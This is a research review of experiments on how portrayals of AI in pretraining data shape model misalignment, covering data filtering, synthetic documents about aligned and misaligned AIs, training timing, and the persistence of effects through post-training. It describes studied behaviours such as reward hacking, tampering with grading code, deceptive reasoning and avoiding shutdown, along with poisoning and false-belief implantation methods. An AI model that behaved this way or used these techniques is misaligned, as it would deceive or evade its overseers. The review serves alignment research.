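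The experiment doesn't provide a way to predict a model's behavior from a count of AI portrayals. If the 14-point fall is spread evenly over the flagged 9.3% of the corpus, it comes to about 1.5 points for each percentage point of text removed. But if hostile portrayals caused the whole fall and made up only 0.5% of the corpus, it comes to about 28 points for each percentage point. An effect that large doesn't fit well with the same researchers' finding that adding about 1% of synthetic text about misaligned AIs raised the rate by only 6 points. Without knowing how much of the removed text was hostile, nobody can say how strongly a given amount of hostile text affected the model.

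### What else changed with the corpus

The filter removed text about AI of every kind, including machine learning textbooks and cheerful product news, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing only hostile portrayals would produce the whole effect, part of it or none. *frontier ai shops should be filtering and generating ai*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, cites the fall from 45% to 31% in arguing that developers should filter their training text. But removing all text about AI would leave an assistant poorly equipped to answer questions about AI, which many users ask. Tice and colleagues say their keyword rules are probably unsuitable for training real products.

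To keep the corpora the same size, the researchers replaced the flagged documents with random repeats of the documents they kept. The filtered model read 453.5 billion different tokens in pretraining and 46.5 billion repeated ones, so its training data differed in repetition as well as content. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where they filtered harmful text from the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model. They left the harmful documents in place but excluded their tokens from the penalty that training reduces, so the model learned nothing from them. The filtered and unfiltered models saw the same documents in the same order, but the filtered model learned from 5.5% fewer tokens. Neither method therefore changes only the content. Repeating 9% of a web corpus seems unlikely to make a model choose more honest options, but a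 control run with 9% of the documents removed at random and replaced in the same way would test this.

Tone is harder to rule out. The paired rules remove documents with words such as "kills", "manipulates" and "evil", so the filtered corpus is probably a little less grim overall, even apart from what it says about AI. *Social Priors* (2026) examined how documents about people mistreating one another affect a model, and any effect might have come from the negative tone alone. To control for this, the study used another set of documents, written by a model, about people suffering accidents and bad luck. These were just as negative but said nothing about how people treat each other. The equivalent here would be to remove an equal amount of grim text that never mentions AI. Some indirect evidence suggests this would have little effect. Minder and colleagues improved a model's results on a set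 of moral dilemmas for AIs by adding reflections on good values to the training text, but saw no similar improvement from filtering out harmful text in general. However, their model was smaller and their test was different.

The 14-point gap could also be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model on each corpus. The standard errors they report, of one to two points, come from the eight question formats, so they show how much the wording of a question matters, not how much two models trained on the same data would differ. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large unless the rates from identical training runs had a standard deviation of at least about 5 points. Tice and colleagues point to research suggesting that training is quite stable from run to run, so chance is probably not the explanation. The consistent results in the table are weaker evidence against chance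 than they appear, because every figure goes back to the same two pretraining runs. The researchers estimate that each run costs about $35,000, which a large laboratory could afford but most academic groups could not.

Finally, the models only chose between written options. Tice and colleagues say their models are too small for long tasks with tools, so the study can't show whether a model that picks "report the security hole" would report it if it had access to a computer. Both models had also trained on about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions during midtraining. A base model might well treat a scenario as an exam question, where the answer that sounds responsible is usually correct. In that case, the misalignment rate would partly measure how often the model misjudges which answer an examiner would mark correct.

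### Whether the filtered model simply knows less

A sceptic could say that the filtered model is no better behaved and has merely never learned what AIs are supposed to do. Tice and colleagues found some support for this with a personality test of about 8,000 questions. Each question has four answers, two of which show a trait strongly and two weakly, so random guessing gives 50%. On general traits such as agreeableness, the filtered base model scored nearer to 50% than the others. It also looked slightly worse than the unfiltered model, scoring higher on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers put this down to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, which pushes the model's answers towards chance.

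But that sort of ignorance should also push the misalignment rate towards 50%, and filtering moved it further away. The unfiltered model's rate was 5 points from 50% on the article questions and 10 points on the textbook questions, compared with 19 and 28 points for the filtered model.

The unfiltered model's answers look closer to guesswork. Part of the reason could be a habit of choosing by position, which was strongest in that model, but this habit is too weak to explain the gap. On most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that always picked the first option on a fifth of the questions, and judged the rest on their content, would choose it about 60% of the time. Correcting for a habit of that size would lower the unfiltered model's rate on the article questions from 44.7% to about 43%. The filtered model is about as capable in general,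 averaging 0.48 on seven standard tests of ability after post-training, against 0.49 for the unfiltered model. Those tests cover only a little knowledge about AI, though one of them, MMLU, includes machine learning among its 57 subjects.

A stronger sceptical argument is that a model that knows little about AIs still knows a great deal about people, and most writing about people treats lying to an employer or secretly copying confidential files as wrong. When told that it is an AI, the filtered model may answer as a decent employee would. That would explain its low misalignment rate. The personality results also fit this explanation if those questions depend more on knowing how a machine ought to talk to its users, though nobody has tested that.

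On this reading, text about AI still makes a model choose worse, by replacing ordinary human norms with something else, but it is uncertain which text is responsible. A neutral article explaining why an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off could make the misaligned option seem more natural, as could a film about a murderous robot. A count of hostile and friendly portrayals would leave out the article because it is neutral.

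Two more training runs could distinguish between these possibilities, one without the hostile portrayals of AI and one without the rest of the text about AI. If most of the fall appeared in the first run, counting hostile portrayals would make sense. If most of it appeared in the second, the total amount of text about AI would be the relevant measure, and the ratio of negative to positive portrayals would matter much less.

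## Adding the same text early or late in training

Tice and colleagues also added text about AI to the corpus. They gave some models documents about AIs that behave badly and others documents about AIs that behave well, and they varied the stage of training at which those documents appeared. They knew the content, amount and timing of the text they added, whereas their filter had removed an unsorted mixture.

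### The documents and the schedules

The researchers started from the 2,671 article questions. In one, an AI designing its successor's training can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. For each question, language models wrote an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the misaligned action, and 2,815 in which it takes the aligned one. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative. They take the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. In total, there are almost 15 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens.

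One model of each type trained on its synthetic documents throughout, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1% of the text at each stage. Another trained on them only in midtraining, where 500 million tokens again made up about 1% of the text. A third finished midtraining without any synthetic text and then went through continued pretraining on a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. All of these models also trained on the ordinary, unfiltered corpus.

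### Rates before post-training

The table gives the misalignment rates of the base models when the prompt told them they were AIs. The change per billion tokens is the difference from the baseline on the article questions, divided by the amount of synthetic text.

| Text added | Stage | Synthetic tokens | Article questions | Change per billion tokens | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
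| None (baseline) | – | 0 | 44.7% | – | 39.6% |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | +1.1 points | 40.1% |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | +45 points | 59.8% |
| Misaligned AIs | Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | +58 points | 67.9% |
| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | −6.5 points | 5.9% |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | −77 points | 4.3% |
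| Aligned AIs | Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | −88 points | 0.6% |

Half a billion tokens, less than a thousandth of these models' training text, moved the rate from 44.7% to either 73.5% or 0.9% when added at the very end of training, depending on how the AIs in the documents behaved. The addition would hardly show up in a tally of the whole corpus.

Text about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers by 6.1 points when 5.5 billion tokens of it were spread throughout training, or about 1.1 points per billion. Half a billion tokens raised the rate by 22.5 points in midtraining, or 45 points per billion, and by 28.8 points in continued pretraining, or about 58 per billion. Each token therefore raised the rate roughly 40 to 50 times as much when all the text came late. Text about aligned AIs lowered the rate, and each token had only 12 to 14 times as much effect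 when all the text came late. This is partly because the rate can't fall below zero, and the text spread throughout training was enough to remove most of the misaligned answers.

On the article questions, natural text about AI had about a quarter of the effect per token of synthetic text spread throughout training. The filter removed about 50 billion tokens of natural text across pretraining and midtraining, and the rate was 13.8 points lower without them, or roughly 0.3 points per billion. The weaker effect is unsurprising, since much of the removed text had nothing to do with how AIs behave. On the textbook questions, which no synthetic document covered, the natural text had the larger effect per token. Removing it lowered the rate by about 0.36 points per billion tokens, while the synthetic text spread throughout training raised the rate by only about 0.1. The late additions also raised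 the rate on the textbook questions, by 20 and 28 points.

These figures are averages and would not hold for other amounts of synthetic text. Tice and colleagues tested their models after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining and found that the rates usually reached their final level fairly early, so the second half of a batch of documents may have almost no effect. If a model had reached its final level by the first test, it would have read only about 84 million synthetic tokens, and a 22.5-point change over that amount is about 270 points per billion.

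When spread throughout training, documents about aligned AIs changed the rate by 35.5 points, almost six times as much as the same quantity of documents about misaligned AIs. A ratio of negative to positive portrayals gives one document of each kind equal and opposite weight, but their effects in this experiment were far from equal.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The simplest explanation for why late text has a stronger effect is that less training comes after it to overwrite it. On average, a synthetic document in pretraining was followed by about 300 billion tokens of base-model training, compared with about 25 billion for one in midtraining and half a billion for one in continued pretraining.

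The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, can't explain the difference alone. Its schedules imply an average of about 0.00016 over pretraining and 0.00011 over the two later stages, which would, if anything, give early text a larger effect. But the rate had dropped to 0.000012 by the end of pretraining and then jumped to 0.000225 near the start of midtraining, so the last part of pretraining probably affected the model less than the averages suggest.

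Density may matter too. In continued pretraining, half the tokens in each training step came from synthetic documents, compared with one in a hundred in midtraining. But making the text denser and moving it to the end of training raised the rate only from 67.2% to 73.5%. Because density and timing changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had no control model that trained on the final billion tokens without synthetic text, although replaying ordinary documents seems unlikely to have changed the rate much.

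Two models had the same midtraining, which included 500 million tokens about misaligned AIs. The only intended difference was that one had also read 5 billion tokens of such text during pretraining. Most surprisingly, that model had a lower misalignment rate, 50.8% compared with 67.2%. If late text simply outweighed early text, the extra 5 billion tokens would have raised the rate slightly or not at all. Instead, they seem to have cancelled most of the effect of the later documents.

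Chance can't be ruled out, because the researchers trained only one model with the text throughout, in its own pretraining run. The models with late additions are easier to compare with the baseline, since they started from the same pretrained weights. The researchers came close to repeating the comparison for text about aligned AIs, which they also added to the filtered corpus. There the rates on the article questions were 4.2% for text throughout, 2.3% for midtraining only and 2.8% for continued pretraining only. So in both corpora, half a billion late tokens lowered the rate at least as much as 5.5 billion spread out, before post-training.

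### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which changed the order of the results and, for one model, the direction of the effect. The rates below are for the article questions.

| Text added | Stage | Before post-training | After, given no role | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
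| None (baseline) | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AIs | Continued pretraining only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned AIs | Continued pretraining only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

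With no role in the prompt, the model that had read 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AIs throughout training chose the misaligned option 8 percentage points less often than the baseline. It also did better than the filtered model, which chose that option 30.8% of the time. The two models that read a much smaller batch of similar text late, in midtraining or continued pretraining, did about 10 points worse than the baseline. Per billion tokens, the effect is about −1.5 points for text throughout training, +19 for midtraining and +22 for continued pretraining. The pattern was the same on the textbook questions, where the baseline's rate was 29.2% and the other three models' rates were 19.0%, 37.9% and 39.0%, respectively.

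A forecaster who knew only how much text about misaligned AIs each of these models was trained on would expect the model with eleven times as much to behave worst, but it behaved best. Knowing when in training the text was added would also help, but only if someone had already run an experiment like this one to find out whether adding it at each stage makes behavior better or worse.

When the prompt called the model an AI assistant, post-training lowered the baseline's rate by 4 points and the rates of the three models trained on text about misaligned AIs by 20 to 26 points. The model trained on that text throughout started only 6 points above the baseline and ended well below it. The two trained on it late started more than 20 points above the baseline and ended slightly above it. Weaker general ability is unlikely to explain the fall in the first model's rate. That model averaged 0.46 on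 the seven standard tests, against 0.49 for the baseline, but a less able model's rate should move towards 50%, and this one moved away from it.

Among the models trained on text about aligned AIs, rates rose more when the text was added late. The rate went from 0.9% to 15.2% for the model with continued pretraining and from 6.0% to 24.2% for the one with midtraining text, but only from 9.2% to 13.2% for the one with text throughout. All three still did much better than the baseline. The researchers attribute the rise to the mismatch between their post-training data and the test. That may explain the rise, but not why midtraining text did worse than text from continued pretraining, which came later and in the same quantity. Midtraining text also did worst in the filtered corpus, at 20.4%, compared with 15.6% for text throughout and 11.9% for continued pretraining, so its poor result is probably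 not due to chance in a single run.

Whether early or late text matters more therefore depends on when researchers test the model. *Alignment midtraining for animals*, which added documents about compassion after pretraining, suggests that text a model learns last "may be more salient in memory", which would make its own results look stronger. It also cites Tice and colleagues for the finding that late text is somewhat less effective, which would make its results a lower bound. The first statement fits the results from before post-training, and the second fits those from after it. Other experiments with midtraining text don't settle the question, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on whether the effects of midtraining survive later training as mixed.

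### Bad text that makes correction easier

Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model improved because early training on a lot of text showing undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They take the idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied toxic language.

Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of 5%, and the researchers trained two models on each mixture. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, at least up to 20%. On one set of prompts, an automatic rater gave answers from the model trained only on clean text a toxicity score of 41.4 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the model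 trained on 10% 4chan text.

The researchers then tried several ways of correcting the models. In steering, they found directions in a model's internal activity that track toxicity and pushed the activity away from them while the model wrote. Weak steering reduced the clean model's toxicity score to 36.3 and the 10% model's to 16.3. After preference training, using the same method as Tice and colleagues, the clean model scored 38.9 and the 10% model 27.5. After training on example conversations, the two models scored about the same, at 39.3 and 37.6. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and models with more 4chan text were more toxic, though still less so than the clean model.

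Their proposed mechanism is about how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions in its internal activity, so some concepts must share. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where *v*ᵢ is a direction of length one that stands for concept *i*. The value is 0 if the concept has a direction unrelated to any other and 1 if it shares its direction completely. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, a concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it stores it in a direction mixed up with harmless concepts, and pushing against toxicity disturbs them too. A model that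 has seen more can have its toxicity reduced with less collateral damage.

This would explain how adding text about misaligned AIs could lead to better behaviour, but it may not be the full explanation. Li and colleagues varied how much toxic text the models read but not when they read it, so their results don't show that early text is easier to correct than late text. They also aimed their corrections at toxicity, while Tice and colleagues aimed their post-training mostly at something other than the behaviour they tested.

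The third reason is timing. The model that read about misaligned AIs throughout had already improved substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training. The researchers didn't expect this, because the model was still reading misaligned documents at the same rate as before. They say that an error in their setup doesn't obviously explain it. Midtraining also brought better documents, longer passages, multiple-choice questions and a higher learning rate, any of which might have helped to correct the model. But the model that first read misaligned documents in midtraining was trained under the same conditions and ended at 67.2%.

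The model may also have learned to recognise the synthetic documents as a type, though the researchers did not test this. It saw 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining, which gave it many chances to learn how they differ from ordinary web pages. Since training rewards a model for matching frequencies in context, it might come to expect misaligned AIs in documents of that style and not in a test question. A model that saw such documents only briefly might not have learned the distinction, in which case the misaligned behaviour would spread further. Researchers could check this by giving both models the opening of a synthetic document and comparing how often the AI in the continuation misbehaves. If the model with more exposure misbehaves more in these continuations and less in the test questions, it has learned to keep the two apart.

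### Starting safety text partway through

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, though with text about harmful requests and not AI portrayals. They trained four models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. They started with only safe text and added safety text after 0%, 20% or 60% of training for three of the models, and never for the fourth. The safety text included harmful passages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Some of the harmful passages also carried a special marker.

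The best time to start adding safety text depended on how the researchers generated answers from the finished model. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started 20% or 60% of the way through training complied least often with harmful requests, and the model that had read only safe text complied most often. The researchers also tried a search method that drops any candidate answer in which the model is likely to produce the marker for harmful text, and with this method, starting at the very beginning worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that the model needs a long time to form a reliable link between the marker and harmful content, but that safety text added before the model has learned basic language and facts may teach it only shallow rules.

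Models that started on the safety text earlier also trained on more of it, so timing and quantity changed together, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because a model that started at 20% of training trained on about a fifth less safety text than one that started at 0%, yet was safer under ordinary sampling. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference is due to timing. Measuring that would require giving every model the same number of safety tokens and changing only when they appear in training.

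The poor result for safe-only text resembles the finding that adding documents about well-behaved AIs helped far more than filtering. In both experiments, models did better after reading about bad behaviour alongside a reason to avoid it than after reading nothing about it. The documents about aligned AIs often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action before rejecting it, so they are hard to classify in a simple count of positive and negative portrayals.

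### Number and share

Using a ratio or percentage also assumes that the effect of one kind of text depends on its amount relative to the rest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of inserted samples, not their share of the corpus, predicted whether a model picked up a planted behaviour. Their models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. If AI portrayals worked the same way, 5,000 hostile documents would have the same effect in a corpus of 100 billion tokens as in one of 10 trillion, though their share would be a hundred times lower in the larger corpus. Percentages from corpora of different sizes would then not be comparable, and a few documents among trillions of tokens could matter more than their share suggests.

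However, the planted behaviours in that study appeared only after a particular trigger phrase. No other text in the corpus showed what should follow that phrase, so the inserted samples had no competition, however large the corpus grew. Portrayals of AI compete with each other. A prompt that calls a model an AI assistant could lead it to draw on a hostile machine from a novel, a product announcement or a help page, and adding more of one should weaken the influence of the others. A portrayal's influence may therefore depend on its share of the texts about AI, or of the texts in which an AI has to choose how to act, and the 99% of the corpus about other subjects could grow without much effect.

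The experiments on AI portrayals can't show whether the effect depends on the number of synthetic documents or on their percentage of the training text, because all the models had 6.9 billion parameters and read almost the same amount of ordinary text. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed number of documents is enough to shape a larger model. A direct test would be to train models on two corpora of different sizes, first with the same number of synthetic documents in each and then with the same percentage.

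## Direct statements, stories and denials about AI behaviour

The synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' main experiments were mostly short pieces about an AI facing one difficult choice. Because these documents hardly varied in approach, the experiments can't show whether it matters how a text makes its point. A flat statement that AIs deceive people, a novel with a deceitful robot and an article warning against deceptive AI might each count as one negative portrayal, but a model could learn something different from each.

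### Two invented versions of Claude

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested direct statements about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task while violating its intent. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents in the style of pretraining text. In one set, Claude aims above all to maximise its reward and hacks whenever it can. In the other, Claude aims above all to do what the user intended and never hacks. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it and use terms related to AI and reward hacking about equally often, so a keyword count would not distinguish them.

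The researchers trained each pretrained model on one of the sets, three times through. They used several sizes from an internal series, up to one labelled XL, and a base model from Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models. The set in which Claude hacks had 149.9 million tokens and the other had 92.3 million. The difference in size probably matters little, because most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens.

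The main test consisted of tasks that a model had written to tempt other models into cutting corners. In one, the tested model must write a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, and the review counts as a hack if it exaggerates the features or plays down reported problems. The prompt included a few examples of honest work and offered a scratchpad for reasoning, which it described as hidden from oversight. Another model judged both the answers and the reasoning.

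| Model | Measure | No extra documents | Claude always hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL | Reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In these two models, both sets moved reward hacking in the direction they described, but only by a few points. There were two exceptions among the other models. The first set didn't raise hacking in model L, and the researchers don't know why. The second set didn't lower it in model S, which often failed to stay on task.

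The XL model reasoned more about reward even after training on documents stating that Claude never hacks. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause is that some of those documents present following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. Someone who scored these documents as favourable would have correctly predicted the model's conduct but not its reasoning.

The researchers then trained the Haiku models with minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, and added two more tests. One checked whether the models tailored their political answers to the user's stated views. The other gave them Python puzzles along with grading code that contained an obvious weakness. The models tailored their political answers more after training on text saying that Claude hacks, and less after training on text saying that it never hacks. Attempts to tamper with the grading code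 were very rare, at 0.09% after the first kind of text, 0.01% after the second and 0.02% with neither.

More realistic post-training removed the most serious of these effects. Hu and colleagues tried training on example conversations and, separately, several versions of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Tampering with the grading code fell to about zero under every scheme. The increase in deception also disappeared under all but one, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Reward hacking remained slightly higher in the models trained on text saying that Claude hacks, though some of the differences may be noise. The benefit of training on text saying that Claude never hacks survived reinforcement learning but not training on example conversations. The researchers think the conversations had more effect because they came from other sources,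 whereas reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers. They expect the effects to weaken further when both are used in sequence, as a developer would use them.

Another experiment suggests that a tendency can persist without showing up in tests. After training on helpful conversations, all the models reasoned very little about reward. They then went through reinforcement learning that accepted hacks as correct answers. All of them hacked more, but the models earlier trained on text stating that Claude hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

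### Salience as something to measure

Hu and colleagues warn that their method made the claims artificially salient, because they generated documents that repeat a few facts and put all the documents at the end of pretraining. Position in training probably explains part of the effect, but the text also differs from what a web crawl would contain. The documents in the set where Claude hacks were generated from seven facts. Three name Claude or Anthropic, and the other four are general claims about reward hacking. These documents total 149.9 million tokens, which would be about 0.03% of a 550-billion-token corpus if they were scattered through it. They would also appear alongside pages about other AI systems and pages that contradict them.

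Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested which features of training documents make a model believe a claim. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to believe one false fact at a time, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each fact, they used 40,000 synthetic documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. To compare features, they started with documents that were vague, inconsistent with the background story and full of placeholders like "[Name Here]", then had a model revise them to improve one feature at a time.

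Stating the fact more directly strengthened the belief substantially, as did making the documents consistent with the background story. Making them look more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. If this holds for portrayals of AI, an anonymous post that says plainly what AIs do might influence a model as much as a laboratory's report saying the same thing.

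With the number of documents fixed, making them more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but it did make the model apply the fact to problems that never mentioned it, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Acting in a new situation is closer to solving such problems than to answering direct questions, so a thousand copies of one film synopsis probably affect a model's behaviour less than a thousand different synopses do.

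The beliefs began to appear after one to five million tokens of synthetic text, and less plausible facts needed more. The probability the model assigned to the false claim beforehand predicted much of the variation in success, with an *r*² of nearly 0.6 on most measures. So the same document about AIs could affect two models differently, depending on how probable its claims already were to each model.

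Given these findings, someone counting AI portrayals could record salience by noting how much of each document states how an AI acts, whether it agrees with the other documents, and how much it differs from them in form. However, Slocum and colleagues studied beliefs about the world. A model might come to believe that AIs deceive people without becoming more deceptive, so feature weights that predict its beliefs may not predict its conduct.

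### Novels, short stories and scenarios

Tice and colleagues compared their scenario documents with fiction. They started with models pretrained on the filtered corpus and, during midtraining, added one of three kinds of text about well-behaved AIs or similar beings. The first kind was their usual scenario documents about aligned AIs.

The second was a set of 5,000 novels, which Aaron describes in *Silicon Morality Plays*, a progress report from the project Hyperstition AI. The novels retell out-of-copyright plots with a kind AI companion added. One is a version of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* in which the companion "doesn't turn evil in the third act".

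The third was a set of stories about benevolent, angel-like beings whose name is a special symbol. According to *Special Persona Training*, a report on how the project made them, the settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its models.

| Text added | Tokens | Number of pieces | Average length in tokens |
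|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario documents | about 500 million | about 680,000 | about 740 |
| Novels with AI companions | 881 million | 5,219 | about 169,000 |
| Stories about the angel-like beings | 346 million | 28,872 | about 12,000 |

The novels are the largest of the three by tokens, but the scenario set has about 130 times as many documents as the novels. The number of scenario documents is an estimate based on the average document length in the full synthetic set. Anyone counting has to choose between tokens and documents before weighing the sets, because the choice reverses the order of the novels and the scenarios.

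The scenario documents lowered the misalignment rate from 30.9% to 2.3% on the article questions and from 21.7% to 0.8% on the textbook questions. Both sets of stories did far worse, and Tice and colleagues call the story results negative. The stories about the angel-like beings did better when the prompt told the model it was one of those beings, which has more to do with identity than with style.

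The researchers suggest that the stories may have failed because they are less dense. A scenario document is almost entirely about what an AI does and why, while a novel spends most of its tokens on other characters, scenery and plot. If, for illustration, only a twentieth of each novel described the AI's conduct, the 881 million tokens would contain 44 million relevant ones, less than a tenth of the scenario set. If this explanation is right, a counter should measure only the length of the passages about an AI's behaviour. *Special Persona Training* reaches a similar conclusion from a writer's perspective. Its author suspects the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy and not repetitive enough to train a model well, and now has less hope for fiction as a way to give an AI good character.

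The other explanation for the difference, which the researchers say may be the main one, is that the scenario documents resemble the article questions. The documents also worked on the textbook questions, so an exact match isn't necessary, but both sets of questions involve the same kinds of dilemma, such as whether to avoid shutdown or deceive an overseer. Huckleberry Finn's companion rarely faces such dilemmas. Tice and colleagues add that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to generalise from everyday kindness to these decisions.

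The closeness explanation is harder to handle in a count than the density explanation. Density is a property of the document, so each document would need only one weight. Closeness depends on the behaviour being forecast, so the same novel might deserve a high weight in a forecast of how patiently an assistant helps children and almost none in a forecast of whether it copies its own parameters to another server. Each kind of situation would then need its own ratio of negative to positive portrayals.

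The stories differed from the scenarios in density, subject and stakes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of density from the effects of the other two. One way to separate them would be to rewrite the scenario documents as long stories with the same decisions. If these worked as well as the originals per token spent on the AI's conduct, density would explain the gap.

Whether a text is fiction matters less than it seems, because the scenario set includes science fiction and film synopses. One synopsis follows an AI called Lumen that designs its own successors and has to choose between giving them good values and making them as powerful as possible. It lists Lumen's reasons for choosing good values, much as an essay would, so someone counting portrayals could reasonably group it with a safety essay but not with a novel. The science fiction passages are harder to score. In one of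 them, an AI that has escaped human control considers neutralising its makers, then decides to reflect on its purpose before acting. The researchers labelled this passage positive, but another reader might call it ominous.

Short stories can also have a strong effect on a model's behaviour under some conditions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. When the user turned rude, the resulting model gave harmful advice 16% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. It never did so when the user remained polite. The 100 stories were 500 to 1,000 words each, so they total at most 100,000 words, about the length of one novel.

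In another experiment, the stories showed a character's dislike of spreadsheets only through body language, and the model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. So a trait can transfer without being stated directly. But these were larger models, trained to write the stories as replies to a user's request, and the tests were about giving advice, as the stories were. The results fit the idea that closeness between the training text and the tests matters.

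*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* compares general descriptions of rules with worked examples. The researchers invented a charter with seven rules for assigning crews to trading voyages and trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about it. Later training gave examples of only five of the rules. For the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed those two rules in use with the same number of tokens describing them in general terms, the gains shrank in both models. Text that shows an AI applying a principle to a case may therefore deserve more weight than text that only states the principle, though the setting is simple and the researchers mostly ran each version once.

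### Warnings and denials

Much of the writing about dangerous AI is meant to warn people, and some of it denies that AIs are dangerous. Anyone counting AI portrayals has to decide whether to count such texts as portrayals of dangerous or safe AI. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, used computer code to test the effect of warnings. He trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on code with security holes, or on text about them, always mixed with clean code. He then asked the model for programs that could contain similar holes.

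| Training text | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about security holes, without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect references, such as fiction and news about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

One way to express how much a warning or denial helps is its relative effect:

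relative effect = (rate after the warning or denial − baseline) ÷ (rate after the plain version − baseline)

A value of 1 means the warning made no difference to what the model learned, 0 means the text had no effect, and a negative value means the text had the intended effect. For the code, the value is (76.7 − 16.7) ÷ (83.3 − 16.7), or 0.90. Every output from the model trained on warnings also included the warning label, so the model had apparently learned that warnings and insecure code go together.

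The sample seems to have been small, since all six rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 outputs for each kind of training. With so few outputs, the gap between 33.3% and 16.7% could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that prose descriptions alone do harm. Enkhbayar also found the same internal features active in a second small model whether or not a warning accompanied the insecure code. He concludes that models don't separate describing a thing from doing it. But the model was writing insecure code in both cases, so similar activity is not very surprising.

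Mayne and colleagues (2026) use "negation neglect" to mean a model's failure to learn negations in training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites their work as evidence that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations. If a model ignored the "not" entirely, the sentence "AIs do not deceive people" would teach it that AIs deceive people, and the relative effect would be 1.

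The documents in which Claude never hacks are partly denials, and they worked better than the warnings in the code experiment. Their relative effect on reward hacking was −0.27 in the XL model and −0.39 in Haiku, which is weaker than the effect of the plain claims. Their relative effect on reasoning about reward in the XL model was +0.25, possibly because of the argument about maximising reward and not because the model missed the word "never". These documents also described Claude following the user's intent instead, whereas the warnings in the code experiment came with the thing they warned against.

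Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, many of which also describe the misaligned option, help to explain the difference. In one, written as a textbook chapter, an AI finds a security gap, considers using it to keep its access after humans revoke its permissions, and reports it instead. These documents brought the misalignment rate down to single figures before post-training, so mentioning bad behaviour is not enough to teach it. A model learns what tends to come next in a text, and in the chapter the temptation is followed by a report, whereas in the code examples "DO NOT USE" is followed by insecure code.

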